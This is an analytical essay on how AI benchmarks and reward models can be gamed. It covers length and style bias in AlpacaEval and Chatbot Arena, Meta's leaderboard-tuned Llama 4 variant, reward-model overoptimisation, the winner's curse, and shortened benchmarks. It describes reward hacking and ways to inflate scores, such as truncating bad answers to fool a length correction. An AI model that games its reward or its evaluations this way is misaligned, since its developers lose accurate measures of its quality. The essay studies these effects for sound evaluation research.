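AlpacaEval's designers knew the judge favoured long answers, but left the bias in because human raters in their data had a similar one. Public use of the leaderboard then showed how much the bias could affect a model's score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested one version of GPT-4 with three prompts. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise, 50.0% with the standard prompt and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

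Their correction begins with a regression, which estimates how much each of three things contributed to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = (a − a₀) + c · tanh(L / s) + (k − k₀) · g

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of winning. The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model (a) and the baseline (a₀). In the second term, L is the difference in length between the two responses to an instruction, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and c is the regression weight for length. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. In the third term, g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and k and k₀ describe how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

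The researchers fit the equation to the judge's past choices. Then they set the length term to zero, leave the other two unchanged, and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. This average estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

For the same version of GPT-4, the corrected win rates were 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. Across all the models tested, the spread caused by asking for shorter or longer answers fell from 25% to 10% of the average score. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This gain in agreement is less certain than the gain in stability, because the sample is small and a resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement. The models that fell most in rank were open models trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues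 consider this consistent with the developers of those models having exploited the length bias.

The correction can itself be gamed. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves the good ones alone, the regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win often at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, a raw win rate of 3.7% became a corrected one of 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of c, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Ordinary changes in length also still affected the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected rate moved between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions.

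Besides length, such judges can be biased toward their own answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, three judges from different companies ranked five models in the same order, which suggests that this bias mattered less than the real differences between those models. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language-model judges with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests of alignment, and found no correlation. A developer who improves a model's score with such a judge therefore has little reason to expect an improvement on the concrete tests. This result doesn't show whether the judges or the tests are closer to what users want.

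### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena supplied the standard for AlpacaEval's correction, and its human voters are also influenced by style. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. LMSYS first ran the site, which later became LMArena and then Arena. The site turns votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal A's strength minus B's.

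LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) matters when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens but hardly matters when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the effect of each feature together.

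Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other three had between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is one standard deviation of the length feature, then between two otherwise equal models, an answer longer by that amount would win about 56% of the votes. This small advantage is enough to reorder a leaderboard on which many models are nearly tied. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article that went through individual votes, had already reported that GPT-4o-mini tended to write in lists with many line breaks and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused somewhat too many requests, the latter being a difference in usefulness rather than style.

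In 2025 the site extended the method to emojis and tone. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Controlling for emojis and tone moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down the leaderboard, and moved Claude 3.7 up.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard, enough for second place. The model that people could download was a different, standard version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. LMArena said that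 Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was "customized" for human preference. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically forbade customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Meta told reporters that it was experimenting with many versions, and it firmly denied having trained on test questions. (Companies could also test several variants on the site in private and publish only one, which is a separate way to raise a score.)

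Style control would have given only a partial warning. It moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, still far above the standard version's final rank. The original controls covered length and formatting but not emojis or tone, so they probably missed some of the tuning. The two versions may also have differed in ways that voters had good reason to care about. Ranks also exaggerate the gap between them, since The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal.

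### When longer answers are better

All of these corrections try to remove the effect of length, but a fuller answer is often better, and a person who votes for it may be voting for the extra information. LMSYS concedes that length may correlate with quality, giving the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

A simple model shows what the correction does in that case. Suppose voters care only about coverage, meaning how much of the question an answer deals with, and ignore padding. Length is the sum of the two:

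vote = coverage
length = coverage + padding

Suppose coverage and padding vary independently across answers, with equal variance. A regression of votes on length then has a slope of ½, even though voters give no credit for length itself. If model A has one unit more coverage than model B and the same padding, its answers are one unit longer and its real advantage is 1. The length correction subtracts ½, halving that advantage. If model C has the same coverage as B but one unit more padding, voters rate the two equally, but the correction puts C half a unit behind. In general, the correction removes a share of A's advantage equal to the variance of coverage divided by the variance of length.

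In the opposite case, voters reward length itself, by half a unit for each extra unit of length, and everything else they value is unrelated to length. The slope is again ½, but now the correction removes exactly what it should. If the quantities are normally distributed, the two cases can produce identical records of votes and lengths, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The correction therefore requires assuming, without evidence from these data, that nothing voters rightly value varies with length once the regression has accounted for which models wrote the answers (and, in AlpacaEval, how difficult the instruction was).

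The correction also assumes that the fitted curve holds at equal length. If a model's answers are nearly always twice as long as its rivals', the records contain few comparisons at equal length, so the corrected score is an extrapolation.

An experiment could test this better by changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. Dubois and colleagues came close by prompting the same model for concise and detailed answers. Such prompts don't make a model more capable, so a good measure of capability should barely change between them. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, which makes it a poor measure. But some readers may well find answers more useful when the prompt asks for all possible detail.

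Whether length is a proxy depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If the goal is to find which model is correct more often, length is a proxy, though sometimes a fairly good one. But raw votes are already close to a measure of which answers people like, and removing the effect of length makes that measure worse for readers who want fuller answers. The same problem arises with tone. In the site's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, and a cheerful answer to that request is a bad one. Because the right length is unclear for many questions, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in each instruction. That removes the ambiguity, but it measures how models behave when users specify a length, which they often don't.

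### Reward models

AI companies also use human ratings for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This training always optimizes directly for the reward model's scores, whereas developers may or may not optimize for the scores of a leaderboard judge.

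*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimised against a proxy reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

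They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the optimised model. To compute it, take answers from the optimised model, find how many times more probable each is than it was under the original, and average the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

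best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model. α is the rate at which optimisation helps at first (this is exact only for best-of-n), and β controls how strongly the benefit declines. Both depend on the proxy's size and on how many comparisons it was trained on. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the optimised model is no better than the original. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

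The researchers chose these equations to describe the data and didn't derive them from a theory. But they chose the form of the best-of-n curve after looking only at n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The proxy score keeps rising because the optimiser selects for it. A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the true score can rise and then fall. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

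| Optimisation | Share of the worst answer | Average reward (proxy) | Average quality (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the gain comes from choosing the first answer over the second, where reward and quality agree. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the reward can rise only if the third answer is given more often. The third answer was too rare before training to have much effect on any check of the reward model's accuracy.

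Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of this fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may give longer answers higher scores no matter how long they already are, and optimisation will make answers longer than is useful. They saw this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Ordinary random error would not produce the fall, because noise that is independent of the gold score makes the true gain smaller but never reverses it when both are normally distributed.

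Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. Two sizes are not much evidence that model size has little effect on when the peak occurs, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which the gap between proxy and true reward grew with the optimiser's capability.

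Some newer methods, known as direct alignment algorithms, train the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to the training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* still lists longer answers and heavier formatting among the things reward models score too generously.

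The remedies researchers have tried help only partly. One is to collect new human comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that k rounds of this should add β d log k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slowed the decline, with smaller gains each time. Another remedy is to average several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. This works better when the models were pretrained separately, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that it doesn't eliminate the problem, because all the models share some faults.

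More data also has limits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula for the best gain in true score that M comparisons can support with a KL divergence of at most K. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so developers should increase optimisation only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

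They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula's R² was 0.992, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990, and with noisy labels the logarithm fitted slightly better than the square root. The experiment is strong evidence that returns on data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. Like the OpenAI study, it used a model in place of human raters. Any difference between what raters choose and what they want would add to the errors these curves describe.

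The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on which answers it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reversed the order of the best answers with proxies that reversed the order of the worst. When the errors were among the best answers, results looked acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed as optimisation increased. A proxy that ranked the best answers correctly was enough to guide training well, even if it was wrong about bad ones. Validating a metric by its correlation with human ratings over all past systems doesn't show whether it ranks the best ones correctly, because a few very poor systems can make the correlation high, as they did for YiSi-2.

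## Choosing the best of many systems on the same test

Developers apply best-of-n selection to whole systems as well as to single answers. They train twenty variants of a model, or write twenty prompts for it, run them all on one benchmark and report the highest score. That score is too high on average, even if the benchmark measures exactly what it should. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each score depends partly on luck, because a test contains only some of the questions it could have, and the top-scoring variant usually had good luck.

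The winner's curse is a form of overfitting to the sample, so testing the winning system on new questions from the same source reveals it. It is also why textbooks tell developers never to tune a model on its test set.

### How large the winner's curse is

Take a test with n questions and a model with true accuracy p, the share it would get right if the test could include every question of its kind. The measured score varies around p with a standard error of

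σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of a score is 2.05 points. If a developer tests k equally good variants with independent errors, the highest score falls below a given value only if all k scores do. The probability of this is the probability that one variant scores below that value, raised to the power k. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 3.8 points, above the true accuracy. The developer would then report about 73.8% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

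A short derivation shows how the bias grows with the number of tries. Let M be the largest of the k errors and E[M] its average over many repetitions. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of the k terms e^(t × error), and each of those terms averages e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential curves upward, e^(t E[M]) is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2

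The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it becomes

E[M] ≤ σ √(2 ln k)

For 20 variants the bound is 2.45σ, above the exact 1.87σ. The bias rises very slowly with the number of variants and falls with the square root of the number of questions. The table gives the average excess of the top score, in points, when every variant has a true accuracy of 70%.

| Variants tried | 500 questions, independent errors | 500 questions, 85% agreement | 10,000 questions, independent errors |
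|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The middle column allows for shared errors. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions. If a test happens to contain many questions that suit all of them, every score rises together, so only luck that differs between variants affects which one is chosen. If two variants disagree on a share d of the questions, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error from this luck is √(d / 2n). Independent errors at 70% accuracy mean d = 0.42, which gives 2.05 points again. With d = 0.15 it is 1.22 points, and the best of 20 looks 2.3 points too good instead of 3.8.

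A disagreement of 15% is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 62%.

Real differences in quality also shrink the bias, as in the regressional Goodhart effect. If the variants' true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average. If σ is 2.05 points and τ is 4.1, the best of 20 variants leads the average by 8.6 points, and 1.7 of those points are due to luck.

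These figures apply only if the developer fixed all the variants before seeing any score. People usually look at the scores before deciding what to try next, which in the worst case inflates the results far more. On a yes/no test of 500 questions, someone who knows none of the answers could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scores below half, and then take a majority vote of the 100 sets on each question. The best single set would score about 56% and the majority vote about 64%, although the true accuracy of both is 50%. Mania and colleagues show that the error is on the order of √(log k / n) for k models chosen in advance and tested on n questions, but that an adaptive strategy like this one can raise it to √(k / n).

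### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

If that worst case were common, popular benchmarks would have lost their value within a few years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten classes), both of which researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They collected new pictures from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran a decade's worth of models on the new tests.

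Every model scored lower. The losses were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which at first sight looks like severe overfitting. But the later models, whose makers had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test, lost less than the earlier ones. On ImageNet the scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. Both figures would have been below 1 if much of the progress on the old test had been luck. The order of the models also hardly changed. The leader on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, almost level with first place, while the much weaker AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

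Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They had asked online workers which pictures showed a given object and recorded the share who picked each one. From the same candidates they then built three ImageNet tests, with average shares of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original test, the models' accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively, so the way the researchers selected pictures moved scores by about 14 points. The headline result came from the first version, whose average share was closest to the original's.

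*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out a flaw in that version too. Nobody can measure a picture's share exactly, so matching pictures on the measured value can produce a biased test. A picture may have a measured share of 0.7 partly because its workers happened to favor it, much as a model may win partly because the questions happened to suit it.

The replication can't rule out that years of reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the order and the slope would look the same, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. But the size of the test makes it implausible that simple selection inflated scores by much. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 pictures, and Mania and colleagues calculated that a developer could try 257,397 models chosen in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of its true value. Accounting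 for the models' similarity raised the allowable number of models about fourfold.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner experiment. It randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition, and private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of entries, the gap was sometimes larger than chance would explain, but it was typically under one percentage point.

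The exceptions are consistent with the arithmetic. One competition had a public test of only 90 examples. At 70% accuracy, the best of 1,000 equally good, independent entries on such a test would score about 15 points above its true accuracy. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller. In a third, the organisers confirmed that the two parts of the test were not random halves of the same data. By contrast, the competition with the most entries, 35,247, had 249,344 public examples, and even with fully independent errors the luckiest entry would have gained less than half a point.

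### Tuning on the test set

Competitions and replications show the combined effect of many people's choices. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) isolates the effect of one choice, selecting hyperparameters by test score. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer picks before training, such as how far each training step moves the model. The researchers tested eight network designs (architectures) per benchmark, with 30 runs for each. In every run they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets, trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, and picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. They then compared the two winners' test scores. They trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks.

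| Benchmark | Task | Average gain from tuning on the test set, by architecture | Runs with no gain | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Simplified digit recognition | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% | None |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% | One neighbouring pair swapped |

Two more language tasks gave similar results, with no change in ranking on one and one swap on the other. The top-ranked architecture stayed first on all five tasks. The pair that swapped on MRPC were only 0.30 points apart, while a single architecture's score varied by over a point from run to run.

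Tuning on the test set often gained nothing because both methods had picked the same model. On CIFAR-10, the gain disappeared when the researchers tested the selected models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, as one would expect if the gain were luck.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should freely admit to tuning on the test set. Openness is sensible, but their result applies to rankings only when everyone tunes in the same way. On MNIST-1D, the best architecture scored 64.59% when tuned without the test set, and the runner-up scored 64.25%. Tuning only the runner-up on the test set would have raised its score to 64.96% and put it first. The experiment also used random search with 30 tries, which does not use earlier scores, and it covers only one search by one team. The researchers note that a benchmark's scores may become inflated over years as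 many groups reuse it.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both the Kaggle study and the work on model similarity, holds that a benchmark can still rank models correctly after its absolute scores are no longer reliable. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The image replications support his view well, since accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than ten points but the ranking of the models barely changed.

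### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Rankings are less reliable when some competitors get many more tries than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many variants in private and could publish only the best score on the leaderboard. For the first three months of 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. It found none from academic laboratories.

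To see how this could affect a score, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating. Their figures are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In a small real experiment, they also submitted the same model twice under different names and received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine in between.

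In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily, and that the two identical models' ratings differed by no more than the stated uncertainty. It estimated that the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. It also said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere, where many of the study's authors worked, to test nine.

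Both sides are right about the identical models. A 95% margin of about 21 points implies a standard error of about 11 for each rating, so two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. Because of this noise, someone who submits two copies and publishes the better result gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

The disagreement over the size of the gain is mostly about how much a company's variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5, close to what voting noise alone would produce. If variants really differ by more than that, the company gains more from testing them, but the extra gain reflects what voters prefer, and LMArena reasonably argues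 that helping developers find their best model is good. Still, a reader who sees one company's best of 27 variants next to another's only entry can't tell which company generally makes better models.

If the early votes still count towards the rating, new ones only dilute the bias, so it does not vanish as quickly as LMArena claims. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after another 2,000 and takes 27,000 more to fall to about 1. LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that providers could never withdraw a score, and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

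Private testing also gives developers access to users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this result doesn't show how much human votes would change, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge.

### Correcting the winner's score

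The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to score the winner again on questions that were not used to choose it. Holding back these questions leaves fewer for choosing the winner, and on a small test the result also depends heavily on how the tester divides the questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, called SIREN, for developers who search automatically for good prompts.

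SIREN starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions that the search did not use. It divides these questions at random into two halves. The first half gives each prompt j a score s_j between 0 and 1, and SIREN turns the scores into weights:

weight of prompt j = e^(s_j/τ) / (sum of e^(s_i/τ) over all prompts i)

Here τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompts. SIREN then uses those weights to average fresh scores from the second half. It repeats this with ten random divisions and takes the mean. For a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions thousands of times and records how much the estimate moves, including each question's effect on the prompt weights.

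Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven openly available models and four search budgets. They used both random search and DSPy, a widely used tool for optimising prompts. The table shows each estimate's average distance, in percentage points, from a reference value for SIREN's own weighted rule.

| Subject and search method | Highest score on all questions | Best prompt on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
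|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN was also correct about whether the tuned prompts beat the default one in 167 of 176 cases, while the highest score was correct in 109. But the choice of reference favours SIREN. The experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. For example, a prompt that gets 40% right receives a weight of 0.525, against 0.475 for one that gets 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, which the best prompt should beat even without luck.

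The middle column gives a fairer idea of the winner's curse here, because it also picks a single best prompt but scores it on questions that weren't used to choose it. The highest score exceeds it by between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all four rows. Even that gap slightly overstates the luck, because choosing on half the questions picks a somewhat worse prompt. Which figure is used can change whether tuning looks worthwhile. For Yi-1.5 on mathematics, the default prompt scored 19.6% and the reference for the tuned prompts was 19.3% at one of the budgets, so the comparison counts tuning as a failure. But the best prompt on one half of the questions averaged 21.1% on the other, so a developer who meant to use only the best prompt would have been right to tune.

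Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods' errors include such differences between rules, and they separately compare each method with its own target. SIREN is a sound way to estimate what its weighted rule would achieve, but developers who plan to deploy one prompt need an estimate for that prompt.

Other remedies limit what people learn from a test as they use it. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout. When a developer asks for a model's score, the system compares the model's results on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, the system returns the training result, which reveals nothing about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Mania and colleagues report that adding noise in this way allows quadratically more queries than the standard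 method in the worst case.

The Ladder, a leaderboard method by Avrim Blum and Hardt, updates the reported score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may already follow a similar rule by convention, since they mostly build on record-setting results and ignore the rest. That would help explain why ImageNet remained so useful despite years of reuse.

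### When the ranking survives

The reassuring studies and the worrying ones mostly looked at different conditions. At 70% accuracy, keeping the average excess of the best of 20 variants below half a point takes about 29,000 questions if errors are independent, or about 10,500 if the variants agree on 85% of questions. The test sets of ImageNet and the large Kaggle competitions are in that range or above it. Many tests of language models have a few hundred questions, and a developer who searches over variants on one of these tests and reports the winner's absolute score should expect it to be several points too high unless the variants were very similar.

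Whether the ranking is also wrong depends on how evenly the tries are divided. Suppose laboratory A's variants all have a true accuracy of 70% and laboratory B's 72%, on a test of 500 questions with independent errors. If each submits one variant, A comes out ahead about 24% of the time. If each submits the best of 20, A wins only about 10% of the time, because both scores rise by nearly the same amount and the highest of many scores varies less than a single score. But if A has 20 tries and B has one, A wins about 80% of the time. Fregonara and colleagues studied equal numbers of tries, and Singh and colleagues studied unequal numbers. If the true gap were ten points, having 20 tries against one would almost never change the order, so the danger is greatest near the top of a leaderboard, where many systems are nearly tied.

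### Why a matching test cannot expose a proxy

None of these replications was designed to find a model that relies on a proxy. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether models had adapted to particular pictures, so they kept everything else as close to the original as they could. For example, mobile phones and cars had changed a good deal since researchers first assembled the datasets in the late 2000s, so they used pictures from that period. This was right for their purpose, but a model that recognised phones by their keypads would have done as well on the new test as on the old one. Only pictures of newer phones would have exposed its reliance on keypads.

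Kaggle's private tests have the same limit, because they come from the same data as the public ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski et al., 2025) describes a competition to find artificial alien signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers matched the average strength of the added signals to the background, but their software calculated the signals with fewer digits of precision. This left a tiny difference that a model could use to tell recordings with added signals from those without, even if it could not recognise a signal.

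Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, were surprised by how little overfitting the earlier studies had found, and they accept that the rankings held up. But they argue that generative AI needs tests made of tasks unlike anything a model has encountered, because people expect these systems to handle new problems. They recommend competitions as the source of these tasks, which suits their employer, but the argument doesn't depend on who runs the tests. The ImageNet replication gives the argument some support, because the small, unintended change in the pictures lowered every model's score by more than ten points, whereas years of competition on the old pictures had no visible effect on the ranking.

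## Question subsets chosen from the answers of earlier models

Shortening a benchmark to save money is riskier than what the ImageNet replication and Kaggle's private tests did, which was to keep their questions as close as possible to the originals. Evaluators who shorten a benchmark use earlier models' answers to decide which questions a new model gets, and often also how to turn its answers into a score.

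Developers want shorter tests because full benchmarks can take a lot of computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that running one model with 176 billion parameters through HELM, a broad collection of language tests, took 4,200 hours of processor time. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMMs-Eval, a collection that includes questions about images, can occupy a machine with eight high-end processors for 30 to 1,400 hours. Developers would also like to test many saved versions of a model during training. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) points out that this testing delays changes to the training and uses computing power that could have gone into it.

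These methods start from a matrix of earlier models' scores on each question. The evaluator uses it to choose a few questions, runs the new model on those alone, and estimates its score on the whole benchmark. The same approach can be used to choose a few whole benchmarks and predict scores on the rest. Researchers can also run the omitted questions to get the actual full-benchmark score, so they can measure the proxy's error exactly.

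The simplest method is to draw n questions at random and use the new model's average on them as the estimate, which doesn't require the matrix. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points. The other methods are meant to give a more accurate estimate from the same number of questions.

### Anchor points

Rajan Vivek and colleagues proposed anchor points, a method that treats two questions as similar if the same earlier models do well on both. Suppose three earlier models, A, B and C, have answered 100 questions. All three got the same 50 right, only A and B got another 30 right, and only A got the last 20 right. The evaluator keeps one question from each group and weights it by the group's share of the benchmark, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A new model that gets the first two right and the third wrong receives an estimated score of 80%.

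Real answers are less tidy, so a clustering program forms the groups. It looks for a set of central questions, called anchor points, that minimizes the total distance from every question to its nearest anchor point. Vivek and colleagues measured distance using the probabilities that the models gave to the correct answer, and a later version uses only whether each model's answer was right or wrong.

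The estimate assumes that a new model will perform similarly on all the questions in a group. But a question on medieval history and one on tax law may be in the same group only because the same earlier models happened to answer both correctly.

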